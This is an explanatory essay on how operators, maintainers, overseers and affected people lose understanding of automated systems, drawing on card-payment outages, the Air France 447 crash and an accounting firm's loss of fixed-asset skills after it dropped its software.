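# How societies lose understanding of the automated systems that sustain them

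## What infrastructure is and what it means to understand it

Infrastructure is a system that other activities depend on and that its users rarely notice while it works. Examples include water mains, power grids, railways and the software that moves money between banks. The word entered English from French around 1927, at first for military foundations, according to Liu, Pawlicka-Deger and Smithies in *Critical Infrastructure Studies and Digital Humanities*. Infrastructure studies, a research field that spans sociology, history and anthropology, examines how people build, maintain, use and forget about such systems.

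Automated systems now run much of society's infrastructure. They fly aircraft, pay benefits, route data and keep accounts, and the people around them may come to know less about them. Often this is ordinary specialisation and does no harm, but sometimes it does a great deal of harm. A card payment is an easy example for introducing the terms needed to tell these cases apart.

### What happens when someone taps a card

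The technology site Silicon Canals gives the example of a €5 coffee bought by card. The terminal passes the transaction details to the café's payment provider, which may encrypt them. The acquirer, a company that handles card payments for shops, then sends a request through a card network such as Visa or Mastercard to the issuer, the bank that gave the customer the card. The issuer's computers check the account and the card's status, apply the bank's own risk rules, and send an approval or refusal back along much the same route. Britain's Payment Systems Regulator shows the same route in a leaflet for consumers.

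No person decides anything along the way, and no money has moved yet. The approval is a message, usually with a hold on the customer's balance. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand describes two later steps: clearing, in which the two banks set up the transaction between them, and settlement, in which the money leaves the account.

Hardly any customers know that the card network can approve or decline a payment when the issuing bank is offline. Visa calls this stand-in processing and traditionally did it with preset rules. In August 2020, Visa (2020) announced a version that uses a deep-learning model trained on past transactions. So a customer may get her coffee based on a model's estimate while her bank is unreachable, and she will never find out.

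### Star and Ruhleder's account

The standard account of what makes something infrastructure comes from *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure* (Star and Ruhleder, 1996), an ethnographic study of the Worm Community System. Its designers meant the system to be a shared library and publishing tool for some 1,400 scientists working on a tiny nematode. Star and Ruhleder visited 25 laboratories and interviewed or observed more than 100 biologists. Most respondents said they liked the system, but most had not signed on, and many had gone to the early web instead.

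The users said the designers had made something good, but it still wasn't infrastructure for nearly all of them, because their daily work didn't depend on it. Star and Ruhleder concluded that the useful question is *when* something is an infrastructure, and for whom. A cook relies on the water system to make dinner without thinking about it. A plumber works on the same pipes, and a city planner treats them as a variable in a calculation. For a blind person without a Braille terminal, the internet doesn't support communication at all.

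They listed eight properties, and Star's 1999 essay *The Ethnography of Infrastructure* added a ninth. Five of the nine explain most of the coffee case.

Infrastructure is *embedded* in other things. A card terminal sits in a shop, the payment software runs in a data centre, and the data centre depends on the power grid. When the payment processor Worldpay had a power outage in June 2026, British pubs and shops lost card payments during England's World Cup match against Ghana (Ingham, 2026, *Worldpay outage leaves pubs and shops scrambling for cash during England match*).

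It is also *transparent in use*, meaning that nobody has to put it together again for each task. The customer doesn't pick an acquirer. (This is nearly the reverse of what "transparent" means in politics, where a transparent agency is one that outsiders can look into. A system that is transparent in Star and Ruhleder's sense is one that nobody looks at.)

People *learn infrastructure as part of membership* in a group, usually without noticing, while outsiders have to study it. On 15 August 2026 Mastercard payments failed across Australia, and Commonwealth Bank told customers to insert their cards and choose "savings", which sends the payment through a separate debit system called eftpos. Xinhua's *Mastercard payments face disruptions in Australia* (2026) reports this advice in one sentence, but a visitor would need more explanation.

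Builders put new infrastructure on an *installed base*, so it inherits the strengths and limits of the older system. American Banker's *Visa blames European outage on systems it had been phasing out* explains that in 2018 Visa was still running its European payments on a system from when Visa Europe was a bank-owned association. Visa was partway through replacing that system when a switch failed. PYMNTS's *Widespread Outages Linked to Outdated Systems* (2026) traced a run of outages that November, from Microsoft's Outlook to American air traffic control, to ageing technology rather than cyberattacks.

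Infrastructure also becomes *visible upon breakdown*. When Mastercards were declined across Australia in August, a Melbourne bar manager told reporters, "Today, cash is king," according to *A scheduled update declined Mastercards across Australia* (Dina, 2026). Mastercard attributed the failure to a scheduled system update.

The other properties are that infrastructure reaches beyond a single place or event, is tied to people's working habits, and has shared standards. *Notes on Susan Leigh Star's The Ethnography of Infrastructure* (2020) lists the original eight properties alongside one added in 1999, which is that people always install infrastructure piece by piece.

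The often-quoted visibility of infrastructure upon breakdown is limited, because a breakdown shows users that a system exists but very little about how it works. Worldpay's power outage, Mastercard's update and Visa's broken switch occurred in different layers, but at the counter each looked like a payment that wouldn't go through. Even Commonwealth Bank could tell customers only of a "global Mastercard issue", according to The Straits Times' *Mastercard payments being declined in Australia, bank says* (2026).

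Each of Visa's data centres had a backup switch, but in 2018 a component in a main switch failed only partially, which kept the backup from activating, according to the company's letter to Parliament in Computer Weekly's *Visa reveals rare datacentre switch fault as root cause*. Tech Monitor reported that Visa had no automatic way to detect such a failure, and that its own engineers took far longer than usual to isolate the fault. Over ten hours, 5.2 million of 51.2 million payments went wrong.

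### Invisible to whom?

The anthropologist Larkin (2013) complains that nearly every study of infrastructure repeats Star's claim that infrastructure is invisible. Larkin calls this a "partial truth" and, as a description of infrastructure in general, "flatly untenable". In one Mumbai slum, for example, residents know the two water pipes by their diameters and by the political parties that supplied them. Rural Zanzibaris can tell how much electricity each of their appliances uses. Municipal engineers in Soweto describe residents as technological experts because the residents take apart, reassemble and hack water meters. Infrastructure can also be staged for show, as when Indonesia's President Suharto launched a satellite by pressing a jewel on a ceremonial dagger.

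The use of meters in Soweto may help explain why some people learn a system that others ignore. *Infrastructure* (Knox and Gambino, 2023) describes how the authorities installed meters in South African townships in the 2000s to counter the payment boycotts of the apartheid years. A household will keep noticing a meter that is there to make it pay.

Repair workers are the other large group to whom infrastructure is visible. Graham and Thrift (2007) argue in *Out of Order* that the usual images of infrastructure hide repair and maintenance, even from social scientists. Mattern's essay *Maintenance and Care* quotes the repair scholar Steven Jackson's remark that fixers "know and see different things" from designers and users. *Internet-human infrastructures* (2020), a study of Havana's StreetNet, adds that the human work in a network is visible both when the network breaks down and at its poorly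 connected edges, where somebody has to keep it working.

This counts less against Star and Ruhleder than Larkin's tone suggests. Their plumber already sees the pipes, and, as Liu and colleagues point out, the 1999 essay includes a wheelchair user for whom the stairs in front of a building are a barrier. Larkin is really criticizing the slogan that infrastructure is invisible until it breaks, which leaves out "to whom". But the correction matters a lot for judging whether a society has *lost* understanding of something, because most users never had it. Discard Studies' *Beyond breakdown* (2017) notes that cars in the global North are so full of electronics that only specialists with the right equipment can service them, while in many Southern countries a much wider group of people keeps old cars running. A Northern driver who can't fix her engine hasn't been harmed by that, as long as the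 garage can fix it.

Researchers have recently begun to describe AI in the same terms, as an often unnoticed system that determines what is relevant before a person starts to think. One of their proposals is to use breakdown as a method. Researchers would let people get used to an AI's help, then withdraw it and see what they have come to depend on.

### Four kinds of understanding

If ignorance as such isn't the problem, the thing to ask is who needs to know what.

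An *operator* runs a system from day to day and takes over when its automation stops. At Visa that means engineers watching a network. It also means the bar manager in Melbourne, who reckoned that as much as 40% of the night's takings might be at stake. Operators need to know what normal looks like, what state the system is in now, and how to do the work another way (the *fallback*). They need all this within minutes, so it has to be a practised skill, and skills fade. Australia's fallback held up partly because people had kept using it. Cash made up 15% of payments there in 2025, up from 13% in 2022, and more than three-quarters of people carried some, in the central bank figures that Dina cites. A fallback also needs supplies. Twelve days after the outage a law meant to keep Australia's cash distribution going came into force, as the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Payments System Board Update*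 (2026) noted. (The timing looks like coincidence; nobody drafts and passes a law in twelve days.)

A *maintainer* repairs and changes the system, so she has to know why it is built as it is, including which odd rules are mistakes and which ones other parts of the system depend on. Much of this is *tacit knowledge*, which people use in their work but documents never fully record. *The Work of Repair* describes the job as ingenuity in finding the fault, followed by a mixture of perceptual, cognitive and manual skill. A maintainer can take hours over a repair, but she needs to know the system's history to do it.

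An *overseer* (a regulator, auditor, court or manager) has to judge whether the system is acceptable. Overseers don't need to be able to repair it, but they do need to know what it is supposed to do, how it could fail, and enough about how it works to tell a good explanation from a bad one. They learn nearly all of this second-hand. After the 2018 failure, Visa Europe hired an outside party to review what had gone wrong, with a scope agreed with two regulators, according to the Bank of England (2019). That arrangement is probably reasonable, but it still leaves overseers dependent on the goodwill of the organisations they oversee and on knowing what to ask for.

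*The people affected*, such as the customer with the declined card, don't need to know about switches, but they do need to know that a person or a system made a decision about them, what information it was based on, and who can change it.

These kinds of understanding come from different sources, so one can be lost while the others remain. Operators learn through practice, which they lose when a machine is reliable, even if its designers remember every detail. Maintainers learn by working on the system alongside people who already know it, so a wave of retirements can eliminate their understanding while operators still run the system correctly. Overseers depend on disclosure and the people affected depend on someone giving them reasons, both of which a company can withhold even if its engineers still understand the system.

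### Nobody knows, nobody may look, nobody remembers

People call a system a "black box" in at least three situations, and the confusion does real damage.

Sometimes nobody could understand the system. Its parts may interact in more ways than anyone can follow, or it may contain a learned model like the one Visa uses for stand-in processing. The engineers who trained such a model can describe how they built and tested it but may be unable to explain why it declined a particular payment.

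Sometimes somebody understands a system perfectly well, but others cannot inspect it. For example, a bank's fraud team can read its rules for flagging suspicious card spending, but customers can't. The bank has good reason to keep the rules secret, because thieves would read them too.

Sometimes people once understood the infrastructure but have since forgotten. A bank might still run a payment rule that a programmer added decades ago to get around a fault in another bank's computer. The fault is gone and the programmer has retired, but nobody dares delete the rule. Success makes this kind of forgetting easy. Knox and Gambino quote an earlier observation, from research on roads, that once a road is finished, the conditions of its construction come to seem unimportant.

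These cases look alike from outside, but their remedies have almost nothing in common. A court can order a company to disclose rules it is keeping secret. An order won't help if everyone has forgotten the explanation; someone has to reconstruct it from old code and former colleagues, if any can be found. If nobody ever had an explanation, the only options are to test the system, simplify it or limit what it may do. It is disputed whether anyone ever understood the whole of a large system, and if nobody did, that understanding was never lost. Owners also have an interest in the confusion, because saying that a system is too complicated to explain sounds better than admitting that they don't want to explain it.

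### Contestation

*Contestation* means challenging a system's output or rules with a real chance of having them corrected, which distinguishes it from complaining.

Appealing a decision depends on understanding on both sides. The person who objects has to know that a decision was made and roughly what it was based on, or she has no basis for an argument. The person who hears the objection has to be able to check the system's output against another source of information. If the clerk can only read the screen back to her, the same system that made the decision also decides the appeal.

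Contestation also differs from having a fallback. Australians who paid cash that Saturday got around the failure without correcting it, which is enough when buying a coffee. But someone billed for a debt by a government computer can't switch to another government, so she has to be able to challenge the bill successfully.

### Who lost what

The best-documented losses of understanding affect different groups of people. When the airliner Air France 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, its operators, the pilots, lacked understanding because the autopilot had taken over the flying that would have kept them in practice for when it disconnected. Staff at an accounting firm lost the same kind of knowledge doing desk work that put them in no danger, and the firm found out only when it tried to work without its software.

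In the American offices that pay unemployment benefits, it was the maintainers who lost their understanding of the system. The programs stayed in use after the people who knew them had left, which makes this the clearest case of forgetting. The network failures of 2003, 2025 and 2026 are closer to the situation in which nobody understands the whole system, since the engineers understood their own parts but were surprised by how the parts behaved together.

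With the Boeing 737 MAX, the regulator responsible for oversight didn't know things about the design that people inside the manufacturer knew. In Britain's Post Office Horizon affair and Australia's Robodebt scheme, people faced debts or shortfalls that a computer had produced and had no workable way to contest them. AI that writes and runs background systems could cause any of these losses, possibly several at once, because it can take over the maintainer's work as well as the operator's.

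## Air France 447 and the skills pilots stopped practising

Air France flight 447 took off from Rio de Janeiro for Paris at 22:29 UTC on 31 May 2009. Less than four hours later the aircraft, an Airbus A330 with both engines working normally, fell from 38,000 feet into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The fullest account is *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French agency that investigates air accidents. The agency took 23 months to recover the flight recorders because the wreckage lay 3,900 metres down.

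The flight had three pilots so that each could rest. The captain had almost 11,000 flying hours. The copilot in the left seat had 6,547, and the copilot in the right seat, who was flying when the trouble began, had 2,936. The right-seat copilot had flown 368 hours in the previous six months, with 18 take-offs and 16 landings. Long-haul pilots usually fly by hand for only a few minutes around each take-off and landing, so he had almost certainly spent the great majority of those hours watching an autopilot.

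### From 35,000 feet to the sea

Forward-facing tubes called Pitot probes catch the oncoming air, and an airliner's computers calculate its speed by comparing the pressure inside them with the pressure of the surrounding air. In high cloud, ice crystals can enter a probe faster than its heater can melt them. The indicated speed then drops far below the real one, usually for a minute or two, until the ice clears by itself.

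This probably happened to all three of the A330's probes within a few seconds, shortly after the captain had gone to rest. The speed shown on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The autopilot and the system that controls engine thrust both disconnected.

The flight computers also switched from their normal control mode to one called alternate law, as they do when the measured speeds stop making sense. In normal mode, the aircraft won't stall even if a pilot pulls the stick all the way back. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle, the *angle of attack*, and loses much of its lift. Alternate law lacks that protection. The controls for climbing and descending respond much as before, but the stick moves the roll controls directly.

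| Time (UTC) | Altitude | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 02:10:05 | 35,000 ft | The autopilot disconnects. The right-seat copilot takes over and pulls the nose up. |
| 02:10:16 | Climbing | The left-seat copilot says, "we've lost the speeds". |
| About 02:10:30 | 37,000 ft | The left-seat copilot has asked several times for a descent. The climb slows but continues. |
| 02:10:51 | 37,500 ft | The stall warning begins to sound continuously. The right-seat copilot selects full thrust and pulls up again. |
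| About 02:11:10 | 38,000 ft | The aircraft reaches its highest point. |
| About 02:11:42 | 35,000 ft | The captain returns. The aircraft is falling at 10,000 feet per minute, and the stall warning stops. |
| About 02:12 | 31,500 ft | The angle of attack is around 40 degrees. |
| 02:14:28 | Sea level | The recordings end. |

The aircraft rolled 8.4 degrees to the right in the two seconds after the autopilot disconnected. The copilot moved the stick from side to side as far as it would go to level the wings, while also pulling up hard enough to climb at up to 7,000 feet per minute. The engines can't sustain such a climb at that height, so the aircraft lost speed.

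BEA finds the first pull fairly easy to explain. The copilot was startled, and he had wanted to climb out of the cloud for some time. His display also showed a loss of about 300 feet, most of it false because the computers use airspeed to correct the altitude reading. BEA has several guesses but no real explanation for why he kept pulling.

The stall warning then made things worse. Its sensors need a good flow of air, so the computers discard their readings when the measured speed is below 60 knots, to prevent false alarms. Presumably nobody had expected an A330 to fly that slowly. Once the aircraft was falling steeply enough, the measured speed went below 60 knots and the warning stopped. When the copilot lowered the nose, which was correct, the readings became valid and the warning came back. It stopped when he raised the nose again. The warning restarted ten times, and at least twice he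 seems to have responded by pulling up.

The misleading stall warning does not explain the crash, though. The warning had already sounded correctly for 54 seconds without a break, and none of the pilots ever mentioned it. BEA thought it was probably too late to recover by the time the warning became misleading.

### What the crew could have known

The A330 didn't display the angle of attack to the copilots. Several computers had detected that the airspeeds were inconsistent, but no message on the screens stated this. The messages listed consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot, and one gave a maximum speed but no minimum. The flight director, a pair of crossbars that a pilot follows to stay on a chosen path, disappeared and came back several times. From 02:10:47 its bars indicated a climb of 1,400 feet per minute. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the autopilot's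 disconnection and the continuous stall warning. Pilots on an A330 also can't easily see each other's stick movements, so the left-seat copilot may not have realised how much his colleague was pulling.

The copilots could still see the aircraft's pitch (how far its nose pointed up) and its engine power, and both said within seconds that something was wrong with the speeds. Airbus and Air France had a memorised procedure for this, which was to turn off the automatic systems and set a pitch and thrust known to be safe. In cruise, the pitch was about 5 degrees. Neither copilot called for the procedure. According to BEA's simulation, if nobody had touched the stick, the aircraft would slowly have rolled to the left and barely changed height. About a minute after the failure, all the displays showed the correct speed again.

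The copilots had enough information to keep flying, but they had to pick it out from many alarms at night, in under a minute, while startled. Their training hadn't prepared them for that. Each had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the previous six months, but they knew the scenario beforehand and the simulator didn't show the error messages. They had done their stall exercises at around 10,000 feet and had expected the warning. In cruise, the normal angle of attack is about 1.5 degrees below the angle that triggers the stall warning, and neither copilot had ever trained to fly by hand at cruising altitude.

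The BEA's evidence better supports the view that the pilots had never learned to fly manually at high altitude than the popular story that they had forgotten how to fly. Autopilots did the flying at that height, so pilots got little manual practice on the job, and simulator sessions didn't make up for it. The term "deskilling" covers both cases, but a refresher course helps only pilots who once had the skill.

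### Thirteen flights that ended well

BEA also examined 13 earlier cases in which an A330 or its sister aircraft, the A340, lost reliable airspeed readings in cruise. The autopilot disconnected every time, and the stall warning sounded in nine of them. None of the records showed a crew applying the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and four crews misidentified the problem. Yet all 13 aircraft stayed within their safe limits, because the pilots roughly held their altitude or deliberately descended.

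Part of the explanation may be that the crew of flight 447 were unusually bad. On a flight by the Brazilian airline TAM in 2003, both pilots pulled up when their autopilot disconnected, one of them as far as the stick would go. But they pushed the nose down firmly each time the stall warning sounded, and the plane's altitude varied by less than 600 feet.

But the same record also means that the official safeguard had failed all 13 times, and that pilots had been making up for it with ordinary good sense. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) calls this "performance variability" and argues that procedures and automation wouldn't work without it, though engineers tend to treat it as a liability to control. That fairly describes those 13 flights, but flight 447 was also an example of performance variability.

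The good outcomes also hid the problem from the people who could have fixed it. Airbus, Air France and the regulators knew that probes iced up and were working on better ones. They assumed that pilots would use the procedure in the meantime, and since no aircraft had strayed far from its path, nobody checked whether they did. French inspectors carried out about 80 inspections a year at Air France, which operated 350,000 flights, and pilots take care to fly well when an inspector is sitting behind them. The airline's own safety review, however, had found that some long-haul pilots handled aircraft poorly and that general aeronautical knowledge had declined.

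### The ironies of automation

Twenty-six years before the crash, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described how this happens in her paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote mostly about industrial plants, but her argument applies almost unchanged to a cockpit.

Designers automate a job partly because they consider people unreliable. They can automate only what they know how to specify, which is mostly the routine work. The operator still does the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate, and also has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

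Bainbridge cites vigilance research which found that even a motivated person can't pay proper attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. An alarm can monitor for problems instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken.

Taking over is harder still, because physical skills deteriorate without use and people recall knowledge quickly only if they use it often. An operator who has been monitoring a process also has to work out what state it is in during the emergency, which she would already know if she had been controlling it by hand. Because she takes over only when something has gone wrong, she needs to be more skilled than an operator who controls the process all day, but years of monitoring have made her less skilled.

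Bainbridge adds that this loss of skill can stay hidden for a generation. The first people to supervise an automated plant used to run it manually and still rely on what they learned then, but their successors never had that experience. She concludes that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a human to step in, may require the most spending on human training.

An invented example shows how quickly practice disappears. Suppose a computer network has 1,000 faults a year and 50 operators who share them equally.

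| Share of faults that automation handles | Faults left for people each year | Faults per operator |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 20 a year |
| 90% | 100 | 2 a year |
| 99% | 10 | 1 every five years |

Suppose an operator needs to deal with 100 faults to become good at the job, which takes five years without automation. If automation handles 90% of faults, it takes 50 years, and at 99% it takes 500. The increase from 90% to 99% is only nine percentage points, but it removes nine-tenths of the practice that was left.

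The ten remaining faults are also probably the hardest of the thousand, because the automation couldn't handle them, and the operator faces them without having practised on the easier ones. The network's owner could cut the staff to five, so that each person got two faults a year, but five people can barely cover every hour of the week, and two hard faults a year still isn't much practice.

*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* revisited Bainbridge's list of ironies three decades later and found that they remained, even though systems had become faster and more reliable.

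### Which skills fade

If Bainbridge is right, pilots who rely on automation should get worse at flying without it. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested this in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* by putting 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots flew routine and non-routine scenarios, sometimes with the autopilot on, sometimes by hand, and sometimes by hand from the basic instruments with the flight director also off. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the researchers counted the tasks in each of three phases of flight in which a pilot made at least one significant error in speed, altitude or course.

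*Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) reports that the pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft well by hand, including those who said they rarely practised. They had much more trouble with the thinking that hand-flying requires, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding which navigational step came next, and recognising instrument failures. Casner told Inside Science that maintaining a mental picture of the flight is "flat-out intellectual work". Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying also did worse on the thinking tasks, which suggests that how people supervise a machine matters as well as how often they switch it off.

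The researchers tested only sixteen pilots, each at one point in their career, so they did not measure decline directly. But research from the 1970s had found similar results. After a break from flying, pilots mostly kept the physical skills they had once learned well, but their memory for procedures and their sense of position got much worse within months.

Haslbeck and Hoermann's *Flying the Needles* (2016) reports less reassuring results on manual flying skills. They had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly an instrument approach manually, without the flight director, and measured how far each strayed from the ideal path. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings than short-haul pilots, flew less precisely. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying hours or time since flight school did.

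The two results are probably compatible. Casner and colleagues were looking for errors large enough to matter in operation, while Haslbeck and Hoermann were looking for small deviations in a delicate task. A long-haul pilot can be measurably less precise than a short-haul pilot and still land safely. She may have more trouble realising, among a dozen messages, that the airspeed reading is wrong and that she should stop climbing. On flight 447 both kinds of skill were missing. The copilot's roll corrections were too large, and nobody connected the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for handling it.

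### Flying got safer anyway

The obvious objection is that airliners have become far safer over the same decades in which they became more automated. Barnett and Reig Torra (2024) calculated that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977. Between 2018 and 2022 it was one for every 13.7 million, a risk about 39 times lower. Automation can't account for all of this improvement, since engines, weather forecasting, collision warnings and crew training also got better. But if the loss of practice were as dangerous as it sounds, we would expect to see some effect in these figures.

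The invented network shows that a system can become safer even as its operators become much less skilled. Suppose the original operators mishandled only 2% of the network's 1,000 faults a year, causing 20 failures. With 99% of faults handled automatically, ten a year reach a human. If the operators' rusty successors mishandle half of those, there are five failures. Even if they mishandled all ten, there would be half as many failures as before.

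This assumes that the automation handles the other 990 faults properly and doesn't add any of its own, as it did on the Boeing 737 MAX. It also counts every failure equally, though those left to pilots may be as deadly as the one that killed 228 people on Air France 447. Even so, accident rates average over all flights, while skill loss does its damage on the few where the automation stops. The safety record is good evidence that automating cockpits was worth it, but no evidence that pilots' lack of practice is harmless. Testing that would require a comparison with the same aircraft flown by pilots who had kept in practice.

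### What pilots must now practise

The BEA recommended regular exercises in flying by hand near the stall, including at high altitude, and training that surprises pilots. Air France had already given its Airbus pilots an extra simulator session in the summer of 2009 that covered high-altitude flight in alternate law.

Regulators took most of a decade to change the training rules. Since March 2019, American rules have required airline pilots to practise recovering from full stalls and other upsets (unintended and dangerous attitudes or speeds) in a simulator, with an instructor's guidance. Pilots must also practise flying manually at low speed, during departures and arrivals, and after losing reliable airspeed readings, as happened on flight 447. Since December 2019, new European airline pilots have had to take an upset recovery course, including at least three hours in a real aeroplane, before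 qualifying on their first airliner. European airlines must also include upset training in their recurrent programmes.

These rules are a real improvement, and most industries have nothing like them. The accounting firm whose staff forgot how to work without its software had no simulator to train them in. But neither set of rules requires a minimum amount of hand-flying on ordinary flights. Regulators encourage it and leave the amount largely to airlines. Bainbridge also pointed out that nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. Instructors can now rehearse frozen Pitot probes because flight 447 made them famous, but the next crew may face a fault that isn't on the syllabus. Simulators are worst at reproducing surprise, since pilots start each session expecting something to go wrong.

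### Who was responsible

In April 2023 a French court acquitted Airbus and Air France of manslaughter. It found that the companies had been imprudent in some respects but saw no indisputable causal link to the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026).

The Paris Court of Appeal reversed this on 21 May 2026, convicting both companies and holding them "solely and entirely responsible" (AFP, *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash*, 2026). Each received the maximum fine of €225,000. According to Airways' *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash*, the court reasoned that the companies could have prevented a "foretold catastrophe" by dealing sooner with known risks, including icing probes and inadequate pilot training.

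Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) contrasts the verdict with a crash investigation that focused mainly on the pilots. That is a bit unfair to BEA, which by law doesn't assign blame, and whose explanations included the missing high-altitude training and the industry's failure to learn from earlier incidents. Still, "solely" is a strong word for the companies' responsibility in a crash where a pilot held the nose up through 54 seconds of stall warning. It is easier to defend as a statement about who had the power to change things, since the companies had years of incident reports and could retrain thousands of pilots, whereas the copilots had less than a minute to act. Both companies deny the charges and said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court.

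## An accounting firm that could no longer work without its software

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes accountants whose software had done one of the harder parts of their job for seven years without any mistake they noticed. When their managers got rid of it, the accountants found that they couldn't do work for which they were legally responsible. Unlike airline pilots, who know they may have to take over from the autopilot and train for it, the accountants had no reason to expect that they would need to do the software's work themselves.

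Their employer is an accounting firm in Northern Europe with nearly 1,000 staff and annual revenue of about €130 million. The researchers call it AccComp, and all names in the case are pseudonyms. An earlier paper on the same firm, *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), places it in Finland.

Fixed-asset accounting spreads the cost of long-term assets, such as buildings and machines, over the years a company uses them. Finnish companies may write an asset down at one rate in their accounts and at another for tax, so an accountant has to track the difference for each asset every year.

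The researchers had planned to ask about automation in general. In the first interviews, in November 2016, three experienced accountants said they were struggling with fixed assets now that the software was gone, so the researchers decided to study that instead. By September 2020 they had held 25 interviews with 16 people: 13 at AccComp, two at the company that made the software and one at the national association of accounting firms.

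### Seven years of correct reports

Before 2008, AccComp's accountants managed fixed assets largely by hand, with a computer system that didn't fit the national rules. That year the firm bought a specialised program, FAMSyst. (According to the 2018 paper, the firm used it for "over a decade".) An accountant entered an asset's cost and how it should depreciate, and FAMSyst did the calculations and produced a report laid out like the tax agency's form. Its maker updated it whenever the law changed. If the agency asked about an unusual item, the answer was often already in the report.

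AccComp took some precautions. It made one accountant the "key user", who attended outside courses and taught the others what had changed. FAMSyst also had a help function that showed how the software had reached each figure. But the firm only encouraged the other accountants to take courses, and nobody tested what they knew.

Sue, who had been at AccComp for 15 years, had done the work by hand before the software arrived. Amy and Mary joined at around the time it was introduced and never learned the harder parts, much as the copilots of flight 447 had never learned to fly by hand at cruising altitude. Bainbridge had warned that people who remember manual work can hide this kind of loss for a generation. At AccComp the loss showed in less than a decade, and Sue also had trouble working without the software.

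### The missing calculation

In 2015 the managers decided to run everything on one accounting system, which had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants went back to Excel. The key user was unhappy with the decision and soon left, and the firm lost much of the knowledge it still had.

The accountants could say beforehand what they wanted from the new system, but they couldn't list everything the old one did. One of them recalled talk of a "luxury feature" that the firm decided to leave out. It turned out to be the function that allocated depreciation differences, the gap between depreciation in the accounts and in the tax return.

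Suppose a company buys a machine for €100,000. It writes off €10,000 a year in its accounts, but for tax it claims €25,000 in the first year and €18,750 in the second. After two years the totals differ by €23,750, and that difference has to appear in the balance sheet. If nobody records it, the books are wrong by that amount for just one machine. Some of AccComp's clients were energy companies with enormous numbers of assets.

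Some months after the switch, clients and the tax agency began asking why the balance sheets didn't match. According to the 2018 paper, nobody had allocated the differences for two years. One client asked how it could trust the firm's figures. AccComp had to hire consultants from the maker of the software it had dropped, who reconstructed the differences in Excel and produced correct tax reports. One accountant thought the firm would otherwise have faced sanctions.

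Carol, who ran the department and knew fixed assets well, asked an accountant where some numbers in a tax report came from. The accountant said they came from the FAMSyst report.

The accountants taught themselves the work again, partly by studying the old program. They could still open old client records in it, so they copied its forms into Excel and worked backwards from the figures to the method. They also read the tax rules and the FAMSyst manual, asked colleagues in other departments, and wrote instructions for whoever came next. The firm held workshops on example cases and sent the accountants on Chamber of Commerce courses, this time with compulsory attendance. By mid-2017 their skills were clearly improving, and AccComp later tried to automate some of the repetitive steps again.

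This recovery went about as well as one could hope, but it depended on conditions that won't always hold. The old program still opened, its maker was still in business and willing to help, and mistakes in a tax report can usually wait a few months for correction.

### How reliance deepens

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the case with a causal-loop diagram, in which arrows show which factors increase or reduce others. It starts with a burdensome task, made worse by tax law that keeps changing and by clients with complicated assets. People can lighten the burden by doing the work attentively until they are good at it, which takes years, or by giving it to software, which helps immediately.

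A side effect of using the software is *automation complacency*, the assumption that all is well without knowing the actual state of the system. Complacent workers put less effort into three activities that the researchers collectively call "mindful conduction".

| Activity | What it involves | What happened at AccComp |
|---|---|---|
| Activity awareness | Knowing the steps of the task, whoever or whatever carries them out | The accountants rarely opened the function that showed how FAMSyst calculated |
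| Competence maintenance | Keeping up with the tax rules | Amy often stopped listening in training, because the software would include any change anyway |
| Output assessment | Checking reports before filing them | The accountants filed reports unexamined, and Mary pasted the software's explanations into replies to the tax agency |

As these activities weaken, people forget some of what they knew and learn less that is new. The task then becomes harder to do without the software, so they have more reason to rely on it.

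Managers are in a feedback loop of their own. Software frees their staff for other work, so the firm performs better. Since nothing seems to be going wrong, managers see no business case for enforcing training. Workers then put even less effort into the three activities, and the firm relies on the software more.

The diagram also includes outside pressure. A profession with strict standards can force an employer to maintain skills it would otherwise neglect, as the rules on pilot training do. AccComp's accountants had legal duties, but apparently nobody outside the firm checked whether they could still perform them by hand.

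The link from lost skill to a more burdensome task, and so to greater reliance, is weaker than the diagram shows, because the accountants found the task very easy while FAMSyst ran. Doing it by hand became more burdensome, but nobody noticed because nobody was doing it. So it is probably better to say that the loop made FAMSyst steadily harder to give up. That also strengthened its maker's bargaining position, since by the end the maker understood AccComp's work better than AccComp did.

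The help function would have kept the accountants informed if they had used it. But the researchers think its existence reassured them, because they could always look up an explanation if they wanted one. Adding explanations to a system therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone will understand it better.

Complacency is easy to confuse with *automation bias*, the tendency to favour a system's suggestion over evidence that contradicts it. An accountant who files a report unread is complacent. She shows automation bias if she reads it, sees a building that she knows the client has sold, and files it anyway because the software is usually right. AccComp's problem was almost entirely complacency, since the software's reports were correct and the accountants therefore had little contrary evidence to ignore.

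### Why nobody noticed

The tax agency and the auditors checked AccComp's reports, which were fine, but nobody checked what the accountants knew. Before FAMSyst, the accountants regularly had to discuss errors and unclear items with the agency, and these conversations must have shown them what they didn't know. Most of the conversations stopped once the software removed the errors.

The accountants also had no occasion to discover the loss themselves. People who can't remember how to do a calculation at least know they have forgotten it, but Amy said the accountants hadn't even known that FAMSyst allocated the differences, or that anyone needed to.

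Managers saw the time savings and a team that was happy with its software. John, the team leader, said the firm hadn't recognised back then that its accountants could lose skills. When the managers decided to drop FAMSyst, they didn't know how much it did or how much the accountants depended on it.

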